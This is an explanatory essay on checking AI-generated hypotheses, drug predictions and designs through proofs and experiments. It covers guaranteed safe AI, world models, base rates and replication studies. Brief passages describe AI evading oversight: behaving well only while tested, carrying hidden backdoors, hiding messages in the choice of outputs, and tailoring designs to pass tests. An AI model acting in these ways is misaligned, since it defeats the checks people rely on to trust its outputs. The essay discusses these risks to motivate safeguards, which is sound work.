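# Checking AI-Generated Hypotheses, Predictions and Designs by Experiment Instead of Proof

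## AI outputs that can be tested but not proven

AI systems now write software, prove theorems, suggest explanations for experimental results and propose new molecules. One way to use even very capable systems safely is to keep them from acting on the world directly. Instead, the AI system (the *proposer*) produces an output (an *artifact*), and people check it before anyone uses it.

A good check on an artifact works without any trust in the proposer. If someone claims that two numbers multiply to give a third, anyone can do the multiplication, no matter whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a swindler or a lucky guess. This matters because researchers have no reliable way to tell from the inside of a large neural network whether it will behave as well in use as it did in testing. An AI system that runs a power grid or a laboratory by itself has to be trusted at every step, and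 some of its steps are irreversible.

How far people can rely on an AI's output depends on how well they can check it. Code that comes with a formal proof can be checked with little effort and almost no error. A proposed drug has no such proof, so chemists have to make it and researchers have to test it in cells, then in animals, then in people. A test of this kind is an *empirical check*. It may be an assay (a laboratory measurement of some effect), a replication (an independent repeat of an experiment), a clinical trial, a field test, or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

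### The gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the strictest version of the pattern. Its framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system or its output affects its surroundings. A *specification* states precisely which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the output meets the specification, given the world model. Verifiers range in strength from ad hoc testing upwards. Near the top of the range is the *proof certificate*, a formal proof that a small trusted program can check mechanically.

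One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is translating a program from C into Rust, a newer programming language. The specification requires that the two programs do the same thing and that the Rust version is free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model covers the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation. If a valid proof comes with it, the guarantee holds regardless of how the AI system was made. Nobody needs to understand the language model, or even the proof, because a proof is easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code.

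Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, describes the arrangement as a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. The system may compute in any way, but it must provide both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and rejects any solution without a valid one, however good the solution is.

Even a proven guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that runs for *n* steps and provably meets its specification in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, that lower bound is about 90%.

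Where the model comes from therefore matters a great deal. Engineers can write a world model by hand for a controller in an aircraft. The world model for a medical diagnosis agent, another of the paper's examples, would have to include a model of the human body, which nobody can derive from first principles. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that people can learn only from data.

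A single application may have some properties that people can prove and others that they have to test. Omohundro gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA. A gatekeeper could block every sequence that is not on an approved list, and a proof could establish that the machine will make only sequences on the list. But a biosafety board would need to use biology to decide whether those sequences are safe.

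### Hypotheses, predictions and designs

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes a similar distinction within science. A computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but chemists still have to make a promising catalyst and measure it in the lab. The outputs that need experiments are mainly hypotheses, predictions and designs. For any of these, it helps to decide before testing what observation would count against it. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an audit of an AI scientist called KOSMOS, treats the system's outputs as preliminary hypotheses and requires each claim to be falsifiable, because language models write fluently whether or not careful reasoning supports the text.

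A hypothesis is a claim about how some part of the world works. The best-known recent example of AI-generated hypotheses comes from Co-Scientist, a set of cooperating AI agents that Google built on its Gemini language model. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and refine the winners.

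José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked the system how certain stretches of DNA get into quite different species of bacteria. These stretches, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance. They can package themselves in a protein shell, the capsid, but the shell needs a tail to enter a new cell, and tails come from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Penadés's group had spent most of a decade working out the answer and had not yet published it.

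Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top one matched the group's earlier finding that the islands pick up tails from various phages and that each kind of tail lets them enter different hosts.

The researchers deliberately chose a question with a known answer. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate. Here the experiments had already been done, so the check was immediate. Penadés explained in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the test had to use questions his group had already explored.

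The step from the published work to the right answer was much shorter than "ten years in two days" suggests. Penadés first thought that someone had got into his computer, and he wrote to Google to ask. According to Google DeepMind, the system had not seen his unpublished work. But it had been given a 2023 paper by his group on how these islands steal phage tails, as New Scientist reported in a passage that a reader reposted under Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days*. At the time of that paper, the researchers believed that the islands could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They learned later that the islands can also use tails floating free outside it.

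That is a fair objection to claims about the system's originality, but it does not affect the hypothesis. The evidence for or against the hypothesis comes from laboratory experiments and would be the same no matter who or what proposed it. If researchers had supplied the capsids with tails from a phage that infects a second species, and the islands' DNA had never turned up in that species, they would have had serious reason to doubt the explanation.

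The case is much weaker evidence of how often such hypotheses are right, because it covers only one question, chosen by people who knew it had an answer. There was no finished experiment to check the other four explanations against. In an interview quoted in *Ay Ay Ay AI*, a Substack post on the experiment, Penadés said that all four made sense and that his group was now working on one it had never thought of. An explanation that makes sense to an expert is worth testing, but the expert's opinion can't replace the test.

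A prediction is a statement about an outcome that nobody has observed yet, such as the result of a clinical trial. In a case from Gottweis and colleagues that comes close to an example, Co-Scientist suggested binimetinib, a drug approved for melanoma, as a treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia. In the laboratory, the drug had half its maximal effect on most of the leukaemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. An earlier trial had found little benefit from the drug alone in heavily pretreated patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment, and Co-Scientist proposed giving it at the start of treatment instead.

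If the system had gone further and predicted that newly diagnosed patients would live longer on the drug than on standard treatment, a well-run trial that found no difference in survival would count against that prediction. The cell experiments could not replace the trial. The paper warns that strong laboratory results do not guarantee clinical success, since the drug may, for instance, not reach the cancer in sufficient amounts or may have unwanted effects elsewhere in the body. A prediction stated as a probability is harder to show wrong, because one failed trial is compatible with a 70% chance of success, so the system's forecasting has to be judged over many predictions.

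A design describes something meant to do a job. Suppose an AI system designs an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, to break down a common plastic. Its output is a string of letters representing the protein's amino acids. The string is neither true nor false, and it becomes testable only once someone adds a specification, such as that the enzyme must break down half of a given sample within a day at 60 °C. Biologists can then put the corresponding gene into bacteria, purify the protein, mix it with the plastic, and measure the breakdown products in this sample and in a control sample without the enzyme. If the two samples show the same amount of breakdown, that counts against the design.

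### How a check can err

A failed test does not quite refute the claim that an AI-designed enzyme breaks down plastic. The bacteria that made the enzyme may have folded it badly, or the purification may have ruined it, so a good enzyme can fail. A useless enzyme can also pass if a contaminant in the sample breaks down some of the plastic.

The *base rate* is the share of candidates that are correct or useful before anyone runs a test. The *power* of the test is the probability that a correct or useful candidate passes. The *false-positive rate* is the probability that a wrong or useless one passes. Suppose a proposer delivers 100 enzyme designs, of which 10 really work, and the assay has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. On average the results come out like this:

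| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme works | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Enzyme does not work | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The assay is right about nine times in ten, but more than half of the designs that pass are useless because useless designs far outnumber useful ones to begin with.

In practice, experimenters see only the bottom row. If *b* is the base rate, *P* the power and *F* the false-positive rate, the share that passes is *bP* + (1 − *b*)*F*, which here is 0.08 + 0.09, or 17%. Estimating the base rate from that share requires good estimates of *P* and *F*.

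Co-Scientist's published results are bottom-row figures of this kind. In one round of the leukaemia work, the system proposed drugs without expert guidance, specialists chose three of them for testing, and one clearly inhibited leukaemia cells. Even ignoring the tiny sample and the experts' filtering, this result alone doesn't show how good the system is at proposing drugs, because the base rate it implies depends on the test's false-positive rate. If the test has a power of 80%, a pass rate of one in three implies a base rate of about 33% when the false-positive rate is 10%, but about 7% when it is 30%.

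Omohundro's gatekeeper, by contrast, has a false-positive rate close to zero, apart from errors caused by bugs in the checker or mistakes in the specification or world model. Its power can be low because it rejects every good solution for which the proposer cannot find a proof. These errors are preferable for safety because they exclude useful solutions rather than admit bad ones.

### What the formal tools leave over

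The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to extend the reach of proof through its Safeguarded AI programme. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that in November 2025 the programme stopped funding its own specialised AI systems, because general ones were improving faster than expected, and turned to a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance. In the programme's thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes tools that fleets of AI agents would use to produce "formally verified artifacts", and considers timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before.

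The thesis lists clinical trial design and energy grid balancing among the possible uses. Trial design shows a limit of such tools. A proof could establish that a trial with a given number of patients will detect an effect of a given size nine times in ten, provided that certain assumptions about the patients hold. But it cannot establish that the drug has the effect, which requires running the trial.

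The same is true of the plastic-eating enzyme and of the four explanations in Penadés's case that don't yet have a finished experiment. There will be many more such outputs, because Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it would open Co-Scientist to individual researchers. Laboratories were already short of capacity before that. For each output, somebody has to decide which experiment would justify relying on it and how much reliance a pass would justify, and they can't assume that the proposer is competent or honest.

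## What an experiment can establish, compared with a proof

Suppose an AI system writes the control software for an insulin pump, and the specification is that the pump must never deliver more than, say, 15 units of insulin in an hour. Programmers can try to prove that the software keeps the pump within this limit. Engineers can also fill a pump, run it on a bench and measure how much it delivers. These two checks differ in ways that matter for most artifacts.

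### The two checks side by side

If the software receives a blood sugar reading every two minutes, and each reading can take 100 values, then there are 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences in an hour. A million test runs cover at most a million of them, while a proof covers them all. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann noted in *Prediction* (2025) that this includes strange cases nobody thought of testing.

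A proof covers only the cases in its world model. An experiment covers few cases, but it can reveal causes that are missing from every model. For example, if the model leaves out motors that stick and then release several doses at once, the proof gives no protection against them. A bench test may reveal the problem even if nobody has thought of it, because the test uses a real motor.

Proof checking and experiments also differ in their errors. Almost all of a proof checker's errors are rejections of good software that lacks a proof, so their number depends on how well AI systems can find proofs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems succeeded in writing software together with a proof 82% of the time in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A bench measurement can lead engineers to accept a bad design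 or reject a good one, and they need further measurements to find out how often it does.

Neither check requires trust in the proposer, as long as people control the rest of the process. They have to choose the conditions and take the measurements themselves in a bench test, and control the specification, the checker and the world model in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models for complex domains. Their co-author Nora Ammann warns in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) against automating this fully, because an AI system's mistakes or hidden aims could then end up in the world model. She wants human experts, helped by narrow AI tools, to write world models that other people can audit.

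Even with a perfect checker, the proposer can choose which passing artifact to submit, and it could use that choice to hide a message or a harmful side effect. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The proposer can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most physical designs can't meet this requirement. Many different enzymes could break down the same plastic, for example. A proposer that knows which test will be used may also fit its design to that test, as discussed in "When the test measures something other than the goal".

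Proofs about different components are easy to combine. If one proof shows that the pump's controller sends at most ten dose commands an hour, and another shows that the motor driver turns each command into one pulse, then the motor receives at most ten pulses an hour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists as a research goal building systems this way from smaller verified components, starting with the hardware. One obstacle is that some AI components have no formal specification to verify them against, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out.

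Test results combine less well than proofs. If a machine has 100 parts that each work 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, all the parts work together only 37% of the time. Parts that passed their tests separately may also interfere with each other. Redundancy helps. If two sensors each fail one time in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. But if moisture can ruin both at once, the rate could be as high as one in a thousand. Engineers also have to find out by experiment whether the failures are independent.

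### The verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee they provide. The right-hand column below gives rough laboratory counterparts, with the plastic-eating enzyme from the previous section as the example.

| Level | What the verifier provides | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | An expert finds the design plausible |
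| 1 | Ad hoc tests | A chemist tries the enzyme on some plastic |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | An agreed assay protocol |
| 3 | Random tests built from a template | The assay at random temperatures and acidities |
| 4 | An automated search for failures | A robot picks each new condition to make the enzyme fail |
| 5 | The same search, guided by the system's internal states | The robot also uses the enzyme's structure |
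| 6–7 | Full coverage if the search ran forever | None |
| 8 | A known limit on what remains uncovered at any time | None |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | None |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read | None |

The paper accepts only levels 8 to 10 for strong guarantees. Testers who find no failure at level 5 have learned something, but they don't know how much they have left untested. At levels 6 and 7, coverage becomes complete only in the limit, which no finite amount of testing reaches. From level 8 up, the verifier produces a number that holds after a finite amount of work. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker.

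Laboratory tests can't get past level 5 because the higher levels require a complete description of the possible cases, so that a verifier can work out what share of them it has covered. A computer program has a definite set of possible inputs, but nobody has a complete list of what might happen to an enzyme.

Clinical trials don't fit the scale neatly. Statisticians can conclude from a random sample of patients, with 95% confidence, that a side effect will occur in no more than a certain share of similar patients. This result is a number, which levels 1 to 5 don't offer, but it isn't a sound bound, because the method gives a wrong answer up to one time in twenty and the result applies only to the population sampled. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off for AI systems: statistical methods suit uncertain systems better than formal verification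 does, but they give only probabilistic guarantees.

The scale also covers only the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models on a separate scale, which runs from no world model, through a trained simulator that nobody understands, to models formally verified against the laws of physics. A level 9 proof about the trained simulator would give a sound bound only on what happens in the simulator.

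### Why testing alone may not be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues' first argument against relying on tests is that tests only sample a system's behavior, so testers can miss a serious failure even after a long search. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. In the worst case, someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. An adversary makes sampling much less informative because he looks for the cases the testers missed.

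The next premise is that conditions change between test and use. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on the same kind of road. (The section "Rare and delayed harms" discusses how much testing such a claim takes.) But other drivers may get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them. The test result would then no longer apply, even though the car had not changed. Dalrymple and colleagues think people should assume such shifts will happen, because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

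Finally, an AI system might notice that it is being tested and behave well only then, which more tests of the same kind would not reveal. From these premises, the paper concludes that any empirical evaluation needs strong assumptions, in particular that the tested inputs resemble those the system receives in use. It therefore concludes that very capable systems need a guarantee derived from an explicit model.

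This argument is about AI systems that act, and it is somewhat weaker when applied to artifacts. An enzyme cannot detect that it is being tested, but software sometimes can, so the worry remains for code. The premises about sampling and changing conditions still apply, but how much they matter depends on the use. An enzyme that works in a closed tank at 60 °C will meet much the same conditions as in the laboratory. If someone released it into the sea, the laboratory test would provide little evidence about the result.

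The paper's best historical example is bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory can do what trial and error cannot. But engineers had to learn the strength of steel by breaking pieces of it, and a calculation about a bridge can be no more reliable than those measurements.

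### What a proof about a physical object rests on

Critics of guaranteed safe AI make this their main objection. Andrew Dickson, whose criticism Ammann quotes at length, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but not that the craft would land, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Dickson adds that a proof about the physical world needs detailed data on its starting state, and that someone has to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, without manufacturing defects or secret changes.

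Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool that searches for inputs that make programs fail. He sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and physical reality. In his view, anyone who offers a proof based on a world model still has to convince others that the model matches the world closely enough, and he would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

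*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains why adding detail to a model doesn't settle whether it leaves out something important. To certify that it leaves out nothing important, someone would have to show that it includes every condition in the world that could affect the result. Enlarging the model raises the same question about the larger one, and a formal specification of the world is itself another model. Tests and formal methods can both narrow the gap between the model and the world, but neither can certify that the gap has closed unless people have explicitly limited the part of the world that counts. A model that is good enough today may also become inadequate when the world changes.

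*Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that an AI system's policy can pass verification and still be catastrophic if the underlying class of world models is wrong. A more ordinary example comes from robotics, where control barrier functions are mathematical conditions that keep a robot out of unsafe states. According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), their guarantees are only as reliable as the robot's estimate of its own state and the model's assumptions.

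A stronger proof can't make up for a doubtful model. Suppose a proof shows that, if the model is right, the pump exceeds its limit with a probability of at most δ, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most μ. Then the probability of exceeding the limit is at most μ + δ. If δ is one in a million and μ is one in a hundred, this bound is about 1%. Making δ a thousand times smaller would barely change it, but better evidence about the motor could lower it a lot.

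Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers informal judgement. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because people need a model they can audit, and they may not be able to audit the system's own. The paper acknowledges that models of human behaviour may have to trade off accuracy against being understandable.

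### A model that errs on the safe side

Ammann's main reply is that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a *sound over-approximation*, meaning it allows everything the real system can do and possibly much more. For example, a model might include only the constraint that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. That constraint can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and it may be enough for a safety proof.

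Let *R* be the set of things that can really happen, *M* the set of things the model allows, and *U* the set of unsafe outcomes. If *R* lies entirely inside *M*, and *M* doesn't overlap *U*, then nothing that can really happen is unsafe. The proof has to establish only that *M* and *U* don't overlap, but the claim that *R* lies inside *M* needs support from evidence about the world.

For the insulin pump, the model might allow each pulse of the motor to deliver between 0 and 1.2 units. Since there are at most ten pulses an hour, the pump delivers at most 12 units in that time, which is below the limit of 15. If the engineers more cautiously allow up to 2 units per pulse, the total could reach 20 and the proof fails, even though the pump may be safe. A useful model therefore has to include everything that can happen while excluding what is unsafe.

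The bound of 1.2 units comes from measurements. Even a million pulses within it would not prove it, because a single pulse of 1.3 units would still refute it. But a bound is a weaker claim than an exact prediction, so it is more likely to be true. This is the strength of Ammann's reply, and it also answers part of Dickson's point about starting conditions, because a proof about a bound doesn't require knowing the exact state of the motor.

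Ammann adds a second safeguard, a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a cautious backup when the two diverge. Her example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how large the simulation's errors can be, but a monitor could detect when real shots deviate from it. Similarly, an insulin pump could have a flow sensor that stops the motor when the measured flow deviates from the model. This works only if the system has a safe state to return to, and a released organism may not have one.

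In a comment responding to Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that people can build over-approximations that are both sound and narrow enough to be useful. He likes the idea of monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. He also complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. He asks for a demonstration project instead of more papers.

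His objection to monitoring is weak, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. His request for a demonstration is harder to dismiss, because general arguments cannot settle whether a sound and useful model exists for some domain. Another commenter thought it unfair to expect a demonstration within a year of the original paper. Ammann herself limits the approach to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it unsuitable for chatbots. Given that restriction, the two disagree mainly about how many important problems fall within those domains.

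### A hard case: is this DNA sequence harmless?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro imagined that DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI systems for biochemical design would make only things that are "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds took this as a demand to prove that DNA is harmless, and said such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what all the genetic material in the human body does, so they can hardly prove how a new sequence will interact with it.

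Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed to judge sequences automatically, and that the machine would only compare them with the approved list mentioned in the previous section. His reply fits the passage about synthesis machines but is hard to reconcile with the one about design systems. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, also describe an AI agent that would verify whether the risk from a sequence stays below a set bound. The agent's world model would have to cover how molecular structures cause disease.

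Ammann defends a version of the harder task, guaranteeing that a virus will not infect people. She agrees that predicting exactly how ill a virus will make someone would require an impossible simulation of the whole body. But for her guarantee, it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. Scientists would model each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. Because this test is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She acknowledges that it is beyond current capabilities.

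The idea makes the problem much smaller but leaves two large questions for experiments. The first is whether the model of those interactions is sound, meaning that it covers every way into the cell. Biologists would have to establish that with real proteins and cells. The second is whether "cannot enter a human cell" is the right specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to exclude sequences that could help to produce toxic substances, and such a sequence could be harmful without being an infectious virus.

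Experiments can't establish that a genetic sequence is harmless. If researchers expose cell cultures and then animals to the sequence's product and see no damage, they have evidence about those cells and animals, at those doses and over that period. They can't test every human body, and they must not deliberately expose people to a suspected pathogen. However, a single well-controlled result can show that a sequence is harmful.

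The approved list avoids much of this difficulty because the proof has to cover only the machine, not the biology. But nobody can make anything new until a biosafety board has approved it.

### Where the empirical error sits

Errors in an experimental check come from measuring each artifact and from extrapolating from the test conditions to real use. For a proof about a physical object, the main sources of error are the world model, the specification's fit to what people want, and the assumption that the object matches its description. Any error in the world model affects every artifact verified against it.

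Suppose a regulator approves 100 pump designs, each with a 1% chance of exceeding its limit in use. If the risk comes from independent errors in 100 bench tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one design is faulty, but almost no chance that all are. If it comes from a 1% chance that a shared motor model is wrong, there is a 99% chance that no design is faulty and a 1% chance that all of them might be. Relying on the shared model is safer if a single faulty design would be a catastrophe, while separate tests are safer if people could cope with a few faulty designs but not with 100 at once.

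With a shared model, one set of experiments on the motor improves the guarantee for every design. But a proposer can also exploit the model's errors, deliberately or not. If the AI system searches for pumps that respond as fast as possible, and the motor model is wrong about rapid pulses, the search will tend to favour designs that use rapid pulses. The proofs will still succeed because they assume the model is correct, so engineers can find the mistake only by building some of the designs that passed and measuring what they deliver.

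## How far to trust a single positive result

When an AI-designed enzyme breaks down plastic in its first test, biologists must decide how far to trust the result. In the earlier example with 100 enzyme designs, more than half of those that passed the test were useless. The same calculation applies to hypotheses.

### The probability that a positive result is right

With *b* for the base rate, *P* for the power and *F* for the false-positive rate, as before, a share *bP* of all candidates are correct and pass, and a share (1 − *b*)*F* are wrong and pass. The probability that a candidate is correct, given that it passed, is therefore

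*bP* / (*bP* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Many fields conventionally aim for a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If one in ten hypotheses is correct, then out of 1,000 hypotheses tested at those rates, 80 correct ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so a positive result is right 64% of the time. If only one in a hundred is correct, 8 correct ones and about 50 wrong ones pass, and the figure drops to 14%, even though the power and false-positive rate are the same.

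A false-positive rate of 5% means that a wrong hypothesis has a 5% chance of testing positive. People often mistake it for the chance that a positive result is wrong, which also depends on the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are correct. If the test detects 80% of correct hypotheses, the chance that a positive result is wrong is 36% at a base rate of 10% and 86% at a base rate of 1%. A positive result is more likely to be wrong than right when the base rate is below about 6%.

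The probability after the first test becomes the starting probability for the second. If a hypothesis has a 64% chance of being correct and passes again, the same formula with *b* = 0.64 gives about 97%. The arithmetic is quicker with odds, because each positive result multiplies them by *P*/*F*, which is 16 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9 after one positive result and 256 to 9 after two.

| Base rate | After one positive | After two | After three |
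|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |

Small experiments tend to have low power, so they miss many real effects. Low power also makes a positive result less reliable. If the power is 20% instead of 80%, only 20 of the 100 correct hypotheses pass, along with the same 45 wrong ones, so a positive result is right only 31% of the time.

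### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the tests err independently, meaning that a wrong hypothesis that passes the first test is no more likely than any other wrong hypothesis to pass the second.

Suppose biologists test whether 1,000 enzymes break down plastic. Only 100 do, but 45 of the other 900 pass the assay. Random measurement error accounts for 27 of these. The other 18 pass because the bacteria that made them also made a contaminant that breaks down plastic. If the biologists repeat the assay with enzymes from the same bacteria, all 18 pass again, along with about one of the 27. Since 64 of the useful enzymes pass twice, the probability that an enzyme with two positive results works is about 77%, rather than the 97% it would be if all 45 errors were random. More repeats would eliminate the random errors but not the contaminated samples, so the probability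 could never rise above about 85%.

Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, also warn that a flaw in an experiment's design can invalidate the original and every replication. A second laboratory that makes the enzyme in yeast and measures the breakdown products with a different instrument adds more evidence than a second run in the first laboratory, because it removes some of the ways in which both results could be wrong for the same reason.

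Judging how far to trust a positive result also requires the actual false-positive rate, which matches a 5% threshold only if the experimenters fix their analysis in advance. If they try five independent analyses and report whichever one succeeds, a wrong hypothesis passes 23% of the time. If 10% of the hypotheses tested are correct, only about a third of positive results would then be right, even if every correct hypothesis passed.

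Finally, experimenters usually have to guess the base rate. The best evidence on how often positive results hold up comes from large projects in which researchers repeated published experiments.

### What happened when researchers repeated published experiments

In these projects, researchers select published results, write down in advance how they will run each experiment and analyse the data, and then repeat the experiment, usually with a larger sample than the original. Most projects count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction. "Significant" means that data at least this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

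*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. The replications had an average power of 92%, so about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if all the effects had been real and as large as reported, but only 35 did. About half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with about a quarter of those in social psychology.

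Experiments in economics replicated more often. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer et al., 2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, and 11 of the replications succeeded. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer et al., 2018) repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals, and 13 succeeded.

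Laboratory biology is closer to what AI systems such as Co-Scientist are now used for. Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers, in part because the papers described their methods too vaguely and some original authors did not share data or materials. They expected about 87% of the 97 positive effects they could compare by statistical significance to replicate, given the experiments' statistical power, but only 43% did.

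The newest biomedical results come from *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, a July preprint by the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026). Fifty-six laboratories repeated experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of whether cells are alive and active, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze test for anxiety in rodents. A committee that could not see the results excluded 53 of the 143 replications, mostly for departures from the protocol or problems with the design or size of the sample. The remaining 90 covered 45 experiments, 9 of which were successfully replicated.

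The broadest project is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which 865 researchers took part (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. It found that 49% of the papers replicated, which is the figure in the table, and 55% of the claims.

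| Field | Positive results repeated | Significant in the original direction | Size of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 97 studies | 36% | Mean correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.20 |
| Economics (2016) | 18 experiments | 61% | 66% of the original on average |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 experiments | 62% | About 50% of the original on average |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 97 effects | 43% | Median 85% smaller |
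| Brazilian biomedicine (2026) | 45 experiments | 20% | Median difference between groups fell from 80% to 8% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (2026) | 164 papers | 49% | Median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 |

The success rates depend heavily on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to the SCORE replications and got rates between 29% and 75%. The highest came from pooling the original data with the new data, which makes success easier because the original result is part of the evidence. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, which counts a real but smaller effect as a failure. The Brazilian rates ranged from 20% to 44% across five criteria.

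The effects shrank in every project. Some shrinkage is to be expected when researchers repeat only positive results (see "Errors from picking the best of many candidates"). A smaller effect may still confirm the main idea of a hypothesis, but for a design it can be as bad as no effect. An enzyme that breaks down 60% of the plastic in the first test and 30% in later ones still works but fails a specification that requires 50%.

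Trusting the first result can be expensive. Errington and colleagues describe how the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in a type of mouse in which earlier studies had found benefits. None worked. Eight had also failed in clinical trials, which cost millions and involved thousands of people.

### What a failed replication shows

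A failed replication lowers the probability that a claim is correct, but often by less than people assume. Suppose a hypothesis with a base rate of 10% passes one test and fails a second, equally good test. The failure multiplies the odds by (1 − *P*)/(1 − *F*), or about 0.21, lowering the probability from 64% to 27%, which is still above the original 10%. But if the second test had a power of 99%, the probability would fall to about 2%.

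The failures in SCORE may be weaker evidence against the original findings than the replications' median power of 99.6% suggests, because that is the power to detect an effect of the size originally reported. For papers whose effects could be expressed as correlations, the median replication sample was 545. A simple study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.25 almost every time, but a correlation of 0.10 only about two times in three. If the real effects are smaller than the published ones, some of the failed replications missed them.

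A replication can also fail because it differs from the original in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama, then the president, as a stimulus. Researchers who repeat it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus matters, and the researchers may guess wrong. Laboratory work has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Brazilian coordinators recorded departures from the protocol in 95% of replications.

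The Brazilian laboratories' measurements also varied more than the original papers reported, which left many replications with less power than planned. Among the 35 experiments that still had at least 80% power, the success rate was 26%, so low power explains only a small part of the failures. The laboratories' results agreed somewhat better with one another than with the originals, which suggests that some of the discrepancy comes from the published experiments and not just from the difficulty of repeating them.

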